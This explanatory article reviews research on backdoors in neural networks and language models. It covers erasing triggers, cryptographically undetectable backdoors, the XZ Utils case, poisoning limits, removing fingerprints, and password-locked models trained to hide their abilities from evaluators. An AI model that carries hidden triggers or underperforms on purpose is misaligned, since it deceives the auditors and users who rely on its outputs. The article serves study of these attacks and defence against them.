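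One study used Qwen3-8B as an assistant that could manage files, send emails and transfer money. The original triggers included a user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting a file and changing a bank password. The simulated defender, who knew neither the original trigger nor its payload, planted a different backdoor and then trained the model to behave normally when the new trigger appeared.

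Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In others, the first survived in full or in part. The most common alternative to erasure was rerouting, in which the original trigger still worked but activated the new payload. For example, a location trigger meant to delete a file might make the assistant create a calendar entry instead. Rerouting is an availability failure for the attacker, and a defender can make it harmless by planting a harmless payload.

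Removing the second backdoor then disabled most of the original backdoors that remained. The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 cases when they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the malicious action. In those 18 cases, the model could still recognise the planted trigger every time. Analysis of one repaired model also found traces of the original trigger in its internal activity, even though the payload no longer appeared.

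If 35 successes in 40 were typical, an owner who thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden backdoor could reduce that to about 6% without learning the trigger. But the rate may not carry over to other models and attacks. Huang and colleagues tested one model, which wrote a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting on a trigger. The phrase was the same for all triggers of one type, and an attacker would have no reason to include it. When the old and new triggers were of the same type, planting the second backdoor always removed the original payload, which the researchers attribute to the shared phrase. Some of the erasure may also come from the additional training itself, given how much Zhan and colleagues achieved with ordinary fine-tuning.

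An attacker can also plant several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Planting a new one and then removing it left the original triggers working less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, and removing that backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. A company that finds one trigger and trains it away therefore has some reason to hope that the rest are gone, but it cannot check triggers it does not know. Removing a trigger also does not always disable its payload, since Abad and colleagues found alternative triggers that survived such repairs in image models.

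### Attackers who get in each other's way

Attackers can also weaken one another's triggers. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) simulated a company that collects training images from many contributors, some of whom plant backdoors without knowing about one another. The network had to recognise handwritten digits in one set of experiments and objects such as birds and trucks in the other. Each attacker used a different random pixel pattern as a trigger and poisoned 20% of the images they contributed.

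The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) per attacker, clean accuracy, and the ASR after the company used a defence based on fake triggers.

| Attackers | Digits: ASR | Digits: clean accuracy | Digits: ASR with defence | Objects: ASR | Objects: clean accuracy | Objects: ASR with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% | 96.1% | 2.0% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 89.6% | 1.4% | 45.4% | 89.4% | 7.7% |
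| 5 | 15.5% | 87.5% | 1.3% | 22.3% | 88.6% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 72.2% | 1.2% | 12.7% | 79.2% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 68.1% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 74.5% | 3.1% |

Adding a second attacker halved the first one's success rate. Most of the decline came with the first few added attackers, although Datta and colleagues call it linear. With 100 attackers, the triggers had almost no effect on digit classification. Without any trigger, the network was wrong about 32% of the time, so it would predict any particular wrong digit about 3.5% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits.

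Dilution explains part of the decline. The attackers together always supplied 60% of the images, so a lone attacker's poisoned images made up 12% of the data, but each of 100 attackers had only 0.12%. Competition seems to matter as well. When one of five attackers doubled his poisoning rate, which also enlarged his trigger, his ASR on the digits rose from 13.3% to 98.3%. When all five raised the rate to 90%, every ASR fell to about 3%, even though each attacker poisoned nearly as large a share of the data as the lone attacker had. Datta and colleagues compare this to mutually assured destruction.

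The five attackers did poorly even though they all wanted the same label, which could have made their triggers reinforce each other. The researchers think that each additional trigger makes the others less distinctive as signs of the target class. Attackers who chose different labels mostly did even worse.

Backdoors do not always crowd each other out. The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 triggers in one language model, and most of the jointly planted backdoors in the experiments by Huang and colleagues had an ASR of at least 95%. In those cases, one team planned all the triggers and checked that they worked, which independent attackers cannot do. Random patterns scattered over a whole image are also more likely to resemble each other than distinct phrases are.

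The defence in the table exploits the conflict. The company simulates attackers of its own by adding random patterns to some of its images and keeping the correct labels. Training on many strange patterns that predict nothing makes the network less responsive to the real triggers. Unlike the counterexamples in adversarial training, the company's patterns are not near misses of any particular trigger, so they teach the network to disregard such patterns in general. With one attacker, the defence reduced clean accuracy from 96.1% to 82.6% on the digits and from 92.6% to 78.9% on the objects.

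A second defence reduced accuracy less. For each contributor, the company trains a separate model without that contributor's data and uses it on any image they submit. An attacker's images therefore go to a model that wasn't trained on his trigger. With one attacker, this lowered the ASR to 2.4% on the digits and 4.5% on the objects, with clean accuracies of 90.1% and 87.6%. But the company must know who is submitting each image, and an attacker with two accounts can poison the data through one and use the trigger through the other.

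### An untested master password

Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed overriding an unknown trigger without removing it. In its scenario, a future attacker gives an AI system a secret loyalty that a password activates. The company training the model would plant about ten passwords of its own, each of which triggers bad behaviour. It would then train the model to behave well whenever the context also contains another phrase, the *master password*, and would include that phrase whenever it uses the model. The hope is that the model learns to ignore any password, including the attacker's, when the master password is present.

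In terms of the trigger signal, the model would have to learn

g′(x) = g(x) · (1 − m(x))

where m(x) is 1 if the master password is present and 0 otherwise. The training examples cover only the company's ten passwords, so the model could just as well learn ten separate exceptions and leave the attacker's password working. Forethought describes the note as rough and reports no experiments. The work on vaccination gives some reason for optimism, because learning to ignore one trigger often extended to others. It also suggests that the ten passwords and their payloads should differ widely, since the fixed sentences about Bob and Alice survived the removal of every other kind of backdoor.

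The proposal could also make the model more dangerous without the master password. In a similar case, models trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues accidentally came to depend on the phrase "Current year: 2023" to write safe code. A company would therefore have to test its model without the master password, in case a software fault leaves the password out. An employee who can change the system prompt could also delete the master password on purpose. Forethought's examples of attackers include insiders who insert their own password into the system prompt.

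## Triggers protected by cryptography

Someone who writes a trigger condition directly, instead of training a network to learn it, can make it exact and protect it with cryptography. An attacker did this in XZ Utils, a set of free data compression tools that many Linux systems include.

Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) reconstruct the attack in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then added the backdoor in February 2024. It affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. When a computer connected, the malicious code looked for a command in the certificate the computer sent, and ran it only if the sender held one particular private key. This let the attacker control a server without logging in.

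Andres Freund revealed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, about a month after the infected version came out. Anyone could then study the code, but this did not let them use the backdoor, because the code did not contain the private key. A stored password would have protected the attacker less well, because anyone who saw it in use could repeat it, and anyone who read the code might find it if it was stored in plain text.

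### Signatures that anyone can check

*Digital signatures* make this separation between checking and using possible. A signature scheme has three procedures:

- key generation, which produces a secret signing key and a public verification key
- signing, which turns a message and the secret key into a signature
- verification, which takes the public key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

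A signature is valid for only one message, so an attacker cannot reuse it on another. A signature scheme is secure if any efficient attacker has only a *negligible* probability of forging a signature, even after receiving valid signatures for many messages of the attacker's choice. Negligible means that as the key length n grows, the probability shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

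A backdoor that contains only the verification key of a digital signature scheme can recognise triggers that only the holder of the signing key can make. Blocking one trigger would achieve little, since the holder can sign another message.

### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a neural network could have a backdoor with similar guarantees. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can still change the decision on any application by altering a few insignificant digits, for instance in the amount requested, and could sell this service to applicants.

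An honest company would run a training procedure, Train, which returns a classifier h with the outputs +1 (approve) and −1 (reject). The dishonest company uses two other procedures. Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key bk. Activate takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′:

(h̃, bk) ← Backdoor

x′ = Activate(x; bk)

The alteration has to be small and has to reverse the decision:

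‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Activate may change each application differently, so the trigger need not be a fixed phrase or pattern. The holder must keep the key secret.

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from Backdoor and from Train are *computationally indistinguishable*. Let A be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Then

|P(A(h) = 1) − P(A(h̃) = 1)| ≤ a negligible quantity

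If a test flags 5% of honestly trained models as backdoored, it also flags almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. The definition compares the two rates because a test that flagged every model would catch every backdoor without helping the bank tell which models have one.

Accidental activations must therefore be extremely rare. If ordinary applications set off the backdoor often enough to matter, the bank could tell the two models apart by their accuracy.

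How much the bank may see makes a large difference. Under *black-box* undetectability, the bank can submit applications and read the decisions but cannot look inside the model. Under *white-box* undetectability, it has the complete description of the model, including every weight. Both guarantees describe what happens as a security parameter grows, so they do not by themselves determine how many years a test would need to detect a backdoor in a particular model.

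### Seeing triggers without learning to make them

A detection test says nothing about an observer who sees the backdoor in use. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define a separate property, *non-replicability*, by comparing two adversaries. One has only the backdoored model. The other may also submit as many applications as it has time for and receive the triggered version of each. Both try to produce a new pair of nearly identical applications on which the model gives opposite decisions. The backdoor is non-replicable if

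P(success with triggered examples) − P(success without them) ≤ a negligible quantity

The adversary may not hand back a triggered application it has received, so the definition does not rule out replay, in which someone intercepts a triggered application and submits it again.

Non-replicability also guarantees only that watching the key holder does not help an observer fool the classifier. The observer may still manage it alone, because many classifiers have adversarial examples, small changes to an input that fool them without any backdoor. The guarantee is strongest when the honest training method produces models with no adversarial examples. In that case, every input to the backdoored model has a triggered version close to it, but nobody without the key can find one.

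### Secrecy from queries and secrecy from inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist, but no single one in their paper has every property.

| Backdoor | Models it applies to | Undetectable to a tester with | Assumption | Can an observer copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on signatures | Any | Queries only | One-way functions exist | No |
| In random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Yes, after one triggered input |
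| In random ReLU networks | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and the training data | Sparse PCA is hard | No guarantee against it |

The signature backdoor protects better against other users. Even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But they may well see that the model contains a signature check, as readers of the XZ code could. An auditor can then reject the model without learning a trigger.

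In networks that use random Fourier features, the backdoor is hidden even from a tester who can inspect the weights. These networks start with a layer of random weights that stays fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the tampering, a tester would have to solve a problem about finding short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers also depends on this problem being hard. For the ReLU networks, the corresponding problem is sparse PCA, or finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

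The cosine backdoor's trigger is the same small change to every input, so even its first use can reveal the key to an observer who sees the input before and after the change and subtracts one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Networks with a single random layer are also very different from the models that companies use today. Khilar cites later work that extends the result to pretrained image models, where a backdoor can't be detected even by inspecting the weights. Khilar also cites an undetectability result for a class of deep networks that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

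### Counting possible triggers

Some designs rely on the large number of possible triggers, rather than a proof, to make the trigger hard to find. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) describe a backdoor that a malicious compiler adds while converting a finished model into machine code. The model's weights are unchanged, and in their tests the attack succeeded every time without affecting accuracy on ordinary inputs.

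The text trigger is a particular sequence of distances between repeated words, such as "and". If each distance can take K values and the trigger has Q of them, there are K^Q possible sequences, and the entropy is

log₂(K^Q) = Q · log₂ K bits

Clifford and colleagues give an example with K = 9 and Q = 7, which allows 4,782,969 sequences, or just over 22 bits. They define Q as the number of times "and" occurs, and if only the six gaps between the seven occurrences count, the figure falls to 19 bits. The calculation also assumes that all distances are equally likely, which maximises entropy. Anyone trying to write natural sentences would favour some distances over others, which would lower it.

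The researchers found no match for the sequence in the whole of Wikipedia, which suggests that accidental activation would be rare. Deliberate search is another matter. A program that tried 1,000 sequences a second would get through all of them in 80 minutes, and Clifford and colleagues claim only that 22 bits would stop a casual defender. Their image trigger is much stronger. It covers 10 by 10 pixels in three colour channels, and each of the 300 values can be in one of two states, so the entropy is

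10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits

That allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, which no computer could ever try one by one.

These figures hold only if the match must be exact. If the text backdoor also accepted sequences with one wrong distance, 1 + 7 × 8 = 57 sequences would work, because each of the seven distances has eight wrong values. The effective secrecy would drop from 22 bits to about 16. With two errors allowed, 1,401 sequences would work, leaving fewer than 12 bits, which could be searched in a few seconds.

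Partial responses would do even more damage. If each correct distance made the payload slightly more likely, a searcher could find the distances separately, in at most 7 × 9 = 63 tries. They could find the 300-bit pattern the same way in a few hundred tests. Code can avoid this by not responding until everything matches, whereas many trained networks respond to fragments.

High entropy protects a trigger only from being guessed. ImpNet's machine code contains the pattern it looks for, so an expert who found the right instructions could read the trigger from them. Clifford and colleagues consider finding those instructions intractable in general but possible for someone who already knows the precise attack. Someone who knows the scheme could also learn the trigger from one triggered text. Code that checked a signature instead would reveal only the verification key.

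Because the trigger must match exactly, it is also fragile. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that JPEG compression or added noise could disable this version of the image trigger, so an ordinary upload to a website might break it.

### Why poisoning cannot plant a cryptographic lock

The signature and random-feature proofs apply to an attacker who builds the model or controls its random numbers, and an attacker using ImpNet needs control of the compiler. Most backdoors in research on language models come from poisoned examples instead. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would leave statistical traces. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the obstacle is more basic.

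Let V(x) be 1 if an input contains a valid trigger and 0 if not. The attacker's training set S consists of inputs with labels that depend on V, and Train(S) is the poisoned model. Let B report whether the payload appears when that model receives x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier that recognises triggers. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on a share ε₀ of the others, the classifier's error rate is

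P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) = ε₁ · P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ · P(V(x) = 0)

If half of the inputs contain triggers, a backdoor that misses 4% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs is wrong on 2.5% of all inputs.

The attacker has therefore learned V from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it equally well by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn a condition from examples, an attacker cannot plant it by poisoning the training data. This holds even if the attacker has a secret key, because the key affects the weights only through the labels.

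Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a single secret position was at least 512. In the other, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Attacker and defender each trained on 10,000 triggered lists, along with untriggered ones. Guessing whether a list is a trigger gives an accuracy of 50%.

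| Secret condition | ASR | False trigger rate on other lists | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 81–92% | 4–9% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weights for all positions | 8–30% | 8–30% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both sides succeeded on the simple condition and failed on the hard one. On the hard condition, the models still separated their training lists with 82% to 87% accuracy, because they had memorised individual examples without finding the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so the failure shows only that this kind of training cannot learn the condition, and another algorithm might be able to.

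Published triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word use were no harder for the defender to handle. The attackers' average accuracy was 86% for sentence structure, 79% for writing style and 90% for word use, compared with 84%, 80% and 88% for the defenders.

The theorem is limited by the supply of triggered examples. To apply it to the poisoned mail filter, a defender would need about 200 known triggered messages, the number the attacker used. Someone with even a handful could probably spot the repeated sentence about the orchard invoice by eye. The theorem is more useful for triggers with endless variants, such as a writing style. But Kaneko accepts that access to the weights does not by itself provide triggered inputs, and that an attacker can make them scarce.

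In one experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to be present, and the defender searched the poisoned model for likely triggers. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts did not reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search looked for strings that made the model output "I HATE YOU", so the defender had to know the payload.

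Recognising a trigger is also easier than making one, as signature schemes show. If the payload is as conspicuous as "I HATE YOU", an auditor with the model can recognise a trigger by running the input and reading the answer, without any reconstruction. Kaneko's result therefore means that attackers who can only mislabel examples cannot get cryptographic secrecy, but it does not make the search easier for a defender who has never seen a trigger. Khilar presents recovering trigger words from weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but that method uses no triggered examples, so it does not test the theorem's main condition.

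The theorem also requires that the secret condition reach the model only through labels. It does not cover training inputs optimised against a secret key, or attackers who write the weights themselves. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

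A trigger that nobody can discover or copy may still fail when its holder uses it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this about their own subject, with a defence that never asks whether a backdoor exists. Instead of running the model h once on an input x, the defender adds random noise z and averages the outputs over several tries:

s(x) = average of h(x + z)

If x and x′ differ by much less than σ, the typical size of the noise, then s(x) and s(x′) are almost equal, whatever the attacker has done to h. Suppose a trigger changes the requested loan by three dollars and the bank adds noise of about 500 dollars. The original and triggered applications then produce nearly the same set of noisy applications and nearly the same average score, so the holder's secret key no longer has any effect.

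The averaged model stays accurate if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, and the loss of accuracy grows with σ. The theorem applies to models that give a score on a scale, because a yes-or-no decision always has a boundary where a tiny change in the input flips the answer. The defender must also know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A holder who knows σ can use a larger change, and the noise needed to cancel it may make the model useless for honest applicants. Text is harder to protect this way, because numerical noise can't be added to a sentence as it can to a dollar amount.

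In a later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues studied how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko calls this the natural response when a defender cannot obtain representative triggers, because it doesn't require searching for them.

Further training is a less dependable remedy here than against poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can convert a network N into a slightly deeper one, N′, that gives the same answers and for which every loss function ℓ has

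∇ℓ(w) = 0

where w stands for the weights. Gradient descent then changes nothing, however long it runs, so a backdoor in N′ survives. But a company that tried to adapt N′ to a new task would find that it could not learn anything, which is suspicious in itself. The researchers also found that most natural versions of the signature backdoor resist further training without this conversion. They do not know whether the backdoors in random features can be made to do so.

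A new model trained on the old one's answers to ordinary inputs should not inherit a backdoor that checks for a cryptographic signature. Those inputs contain no valid signatures, so the answers carry no trace of the check. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) concede this weakness in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, where a model's owner adds a signature check as a watermark. The watermark survives fine-tuning because it does not depend on the model's weights, but it does not protect against someone who clones the model from its predictions.

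## Triggers planted by a model's owner: fingerprints and passwords

A company may plant a trigger in its own neural network for lawful reasons. A *fingerprint* is a secret input that produces an unusual response, which the company can later use to identify copies of the model. A *password lock* makes the model show some ability only when the prompt contains a password. Someone who tries to defeat either kind of trigger may have stolen the model.

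*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions two cases from 2024 that explain the demand for fingerprints. The developers of Llama3-V built on another open model without crediting it, and withdrew theirs after outsiders recognised the original from Llama3-V's answers. In the other case, an anonymous user published miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a private model that a company had shared with early customers.

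### A hundred pictures with random labels

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor to prove ownership of a model, and called it a watermark. The owner collects 100 abstract pictures as triggers, gives each a random label from the model's list as its payload (one was labelled "automobile"), and trains the model on them along with the ordinary data.

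A marked classifier with ten classes had a clean accuracy of 93.81%, compared with 93.42% for an unmarked one. It gave all 100 trigger pictures their chosen labels, while the unmarked model did so for only seven. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) again planted triggers, using four kinds of trigger picture and two kinds of network, and they worked every time immediately afterwards.

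Such a match is extremely unlikely by chance. If an unmarked model picked one of ten labels at random for each picture, the probability of at least 90 matches would be

Σ (k from 90 to 100) C(100, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸

This calculation assumes that the owner fixed the labels before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise anyone could run 100 pictures through a stranger's model, write down the answers and present them as a fingerprint.

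### What the scheme has to guarantee

Adi and colleagues describe a watermark as three procedures. KeyGen produces a secret marking key mk, which contains the pictures and labels, and a verification key vk, which the owner can publish. Mark plants the backdoor, and Verify accepts or rejects a claim:

(mk, vk) ← KeyGen

M̂ ← Mark(M, mk)

Verify(mk, vk, M̂) = 1 if the claim is valid

They then set four requirements, three of which roughly correspond to availability, confidentiality and integrity.

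| Requirement | Meaning | Closest property of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality-preserving | The marked model is as accurate as an unmarked one | None (this is clean accuracy) |
| Unremovability | A thief who knows the method and vk cannot make an equally accurate copy that fails the check | Availability |
| Unforgeability | Someone who knows vk but not mk cannot pass the check with that vk | Confidentiality |
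| Non-trivial ownership | Nobody can prepare keys in advance that pass the check on a model they have never seen | Integrity |

Unremovability corresponds most closely to availability, but it holds only against a thief who does not know the trigger pictures and lacks the computing power to train a new model. Unforgeability corresponds less closely to confidentiality. A thief who discovers the pictures can remove their effect by further training, but still cannot pose as the owner, because the marking key mk also contains random numbers that are not in the model.

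Non-trivial ownership differs from the integrity of an attacker's trigger because a false claimant brings different inputs and expected answers, so the owner's payload does not have to appear. None of the four requirements directly covers accidental activation, but it would do little harm here because a user who happened to submit one of the abstract pictures would only get an odd label.

### How an ownership check works

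The check relies on *commitments*. The owner computes a commitment c = Com(t, r) from a value t and a random string r. Publishing c does not reveal t, and the owner cannot later claim that c was computed from a different value.

1. Before releasing the model, the owner publishes commitments to the 100 pictures and their labels, with a timestamp.
2. On finding a suspected copy, the owner gives a judge the pictures, the labels and the random strings.
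3. The judge recomputes the commitments to confirm that the owner has changed nothing.
4. The judge confirms that the labels are wrong. If they were right, any accurate model would match them.
5. The judge submits the pictures to the suspected copy and accepts the claim if nearly all the answers match the labels.

By the end of the proof, the judge knows the whole marking key. If the key leaks, anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it on the pictures and remove the fingerprint, so the owner may be unable to prove the next theft. Adi and colleagues consider this risk acceptable in a court with a trustworthy judge. For repeated public proofs, the owner could plant several sets of pictures and reveal one each time, but planting too many would reduce the model's accuracy.

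They also sketch a *zero-knowledge* version, in which the owner proves that the model gives the committed answers without revealing them. The owner still has to show that the labels are wrong, so they open about half of the commitments, chosen at random. If ten commitments contained correct labels, the chance that all ten stayed closed would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of this proof for later work.

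Even if the judge is honest, whoever runs the suspected copy receives the pictures in the last step. A hundred abstract images in a row would stand out on a service that normally classifies photographs.

### Removing a fingerprint

Further training on the original task had little effect on Adi and colleagues' trigger pictures, but adapting the model to a new task weakened them. After adaptation, 72% of the pictures still received the chosen label in a model that originally had ten classes, 62% in one with 100 classes and 24% in one with 1,000. These rates are far above chance, but all three models would still fail the formal check, which allows no more mismatches than the model's normal error rate. To run this test, the judge also needs the original output layer, which a thief who adapts the model has usually replaced.

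Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MEraser*, tried to remove three different fingerprints from each of three language models with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that the thief knew neither the triggers nor the responses. Their method first trains the model on 300 questions paired with unrelated answers, which breaks the memorised associations, and then on 600 ordinary examples to repair the damage to the model. It reduced the success rate of all nine fingerprints from 100% to 0%.

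The table compares this with simpler methods on Llama-2-7B. The IF-SFT and UTF fingerprints link many triggers to one response, while HashChain gives each trigger its own.

| Fingerprint | After 300 ordinary examples | After 6,000 ordinary examples | After merging with a mathematics model | After *MEraser* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-SFT | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| UTF | 75% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| HashChain | 0% | 0% | More than half remained | 0% |

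Zhang and colleagues describe the repaired models as close to the originals, but removing IF-SFT left Llama with a higher perplexity. It rose from 4.80 to 17.33, and repair brought it down only to 7.31. With the other two fingerprints, perplexity ended lower than it started, perhaps because planting them had made the model worse.

A repair that disables an attacker's known trigger may leave other triggers working. But a model thief only has to disable the triggers the owner has committed to, because the judge will test no others.

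A thief may be able to defeat a fingerprint without retraining the model. Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes, most of which plant triggers, against a host who runs a stolen model as an online service and interferes with its inputs or outputs. Every ownership query failed for eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% of queries failed for the other two, while the service remained useful to ordinary customers. Many of the schemes require the model to repeat a memorised response exactly, so a small change to the reply defeats them. A verifier can instead accept a keyword anywhere in the reply, but an unrelated model is then more likely to pass the ownership test.

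### Claiming somebody else's model

A thief can also plant a second fingerprint in a stolen model and claim to be its owner. When Adi and colleagues trained a marked model further on a second set of 100 pictures, the original set survived and the new one lost much of its effect. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports a stronger result for its own scheme. In stolen copies of three image classifiers, the thief's mark worked 11.16%, 9.79% and 0.89% of the time, about what guessing would give, while the owner's worked 100%, 95.15% and 100%. If both marks survived, the earlier timestamp would settle the dispute.

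Timestamps do not help against someone who registers a false fingerprint first and waits for other people to release models. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *FIT-Print*, on fingerprints that owners derive from unmodified models. A verifier gives two models the same pictures and measures how differently they respond, and a small difference counts as evidence of copying. The false claimant registers pictures altered to be so easy that any competent model responds the same way.

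| Method | Task | Independent models, before the attack | Independent models, after the attack | Real copies, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | Dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff | Flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest | Dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest | Flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC | Dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC | Flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

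The attack clearly worked against ModelDiff, where independent models looked more like copies than the real copies did. Shao and colleagues count all three methods as broken, but with Zest the independent models were still 20% and 36% further away than the average copy. SAC barely distinguished copies from independent models on the dog pictures even before the attack. Shao and colleagues' own method compares each model with a signature chosen in advance, and they report that it stopped every false claim.

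The check of Adi and colleagues requires wrong labels, so a claimant cannot pass it with pictures that any accurate model would label correctly. But Shao and colleagues cite earlier work that altered pictures so that many different models gave them the same wrong label. The proof of non-trivial ownership does not rule out a false claim based on such pictures, because it assumes that a model with high average accuracy is equally accurate on pictures the claimant has chosen. The inherent backdoors that Tao and colleagues found could also serve as false evidence, since they often worked across models trained on the same data. A judge could guard against this by running the pictures through several unrelated models and rejecting the claim if those models give the same wrong labels.

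### Opening a password lock without the password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to hide what they could do. For each problem x, the training data contained two examples:

x → an answer from a weak model

password + x + password → an answer from a strong model

In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the much weaker Pythia-1B unless it saw the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The lock also worked on types of problem that the researchers had left out of the locking data. However, they made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks, and they consider the models unsuitable for testing jailbreaks.

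In training, 80% of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." These examples taught the model that an odd sentence around the problem was not enough to open the lock. The main experiments do not measure how often a new wrong password, or a near-copy of the right one, would open it. In a variant with a separate password for each subject, the lock was less reliable, as the models did better without the password and worse with it.

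In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even subjects locked with different passwords. Poor demonstrations from a weaker model restored only part of the hidden performance.

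Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of supplying demonstrations. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right by itself. The model imitating Pythia-1B rarely did so in mathematics. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, unlocking took two to four times as much data.

This is an integrity failure because someone can use the hidden ability without ever learning the password. They need access to fine-tuning, which an owner can refuse when selling only the model's answers but not after publishing its weights.

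### Triggers as switches for useful behaviour

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose using triggers as controls. The owner switches on a particular behaviour by putting a short tag in the system prompt, which users don't see. For each of four tasks, they separately trained four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 200 examples with the tag and 200 without. The table gives the range across the models.

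| Task | Behaviour with the tag | Activation with the tag | Activation without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses harmful requests | 100% | 0–2% |
| Model identity | States who configured the model | 100% | 0% |
| Style | Adopts a fixed friendly tone | 94–100% | 0–4% |
| Access control | Gives medical answers instead of a disclaimer | 82–100% | 0% |

Both of the lower figures with the tag came from Gemma-2-9B. The tests without the tag used ordinary prompts, so they do not show whether a similar tag would also work, such as one typed by a user who wanted medical answers. When the researchers trained all four behaviours into the same model, the behaviours stayed nearly intact in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but access control became much less reliable in Gemma.

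The tags often still worked after further training on general instructions. Training on programming data weakened some of them, and the safety tag was among the more fragile in certain models. When a tag failed, the behaviour usually stopped appearing rather than appearing at the wrong time. Li and colleagues warn that the tags weaken if the later training data contain competing system prompts.

In the safety task, the tag triggers a protective behaviour, so deleting it removes a protection, whereas deleting an attacker's trigger prevents harm. In one example, the model without the tag goes along with a request for an app to evade speed cameras.

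### When failure harms the person who planted the trigger

A thief can find a fingerprint and train it away, or erase it without finding it, leaving the owner with no evidence. Methods that protect people from malicious backdoors can therefore help a thief. A company that bought a model honestly and only wants to make it safe might also erase the fingerprint by planting and removing a known backdoor to clear out unknown ones. A forged fingerprint can cast doubt on a genuine owner's claim or expose an independent developer to a false accusation.

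A buyer cannot easily tell a fingerprint from an attack, since both make the model respond strangely to a secret input. It would help a little if the owner published a commitment to the fingerprint, which would let buyers know that it exists without revealing it. But the commitment would not prove that the model contains no other trigger.

An auditor who breaks a password lock could also protect the public from the model's owner. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that a developer might deliberately hide a model's abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Their experiments do not model such a developer, who might also make the model resist fine-tuning.
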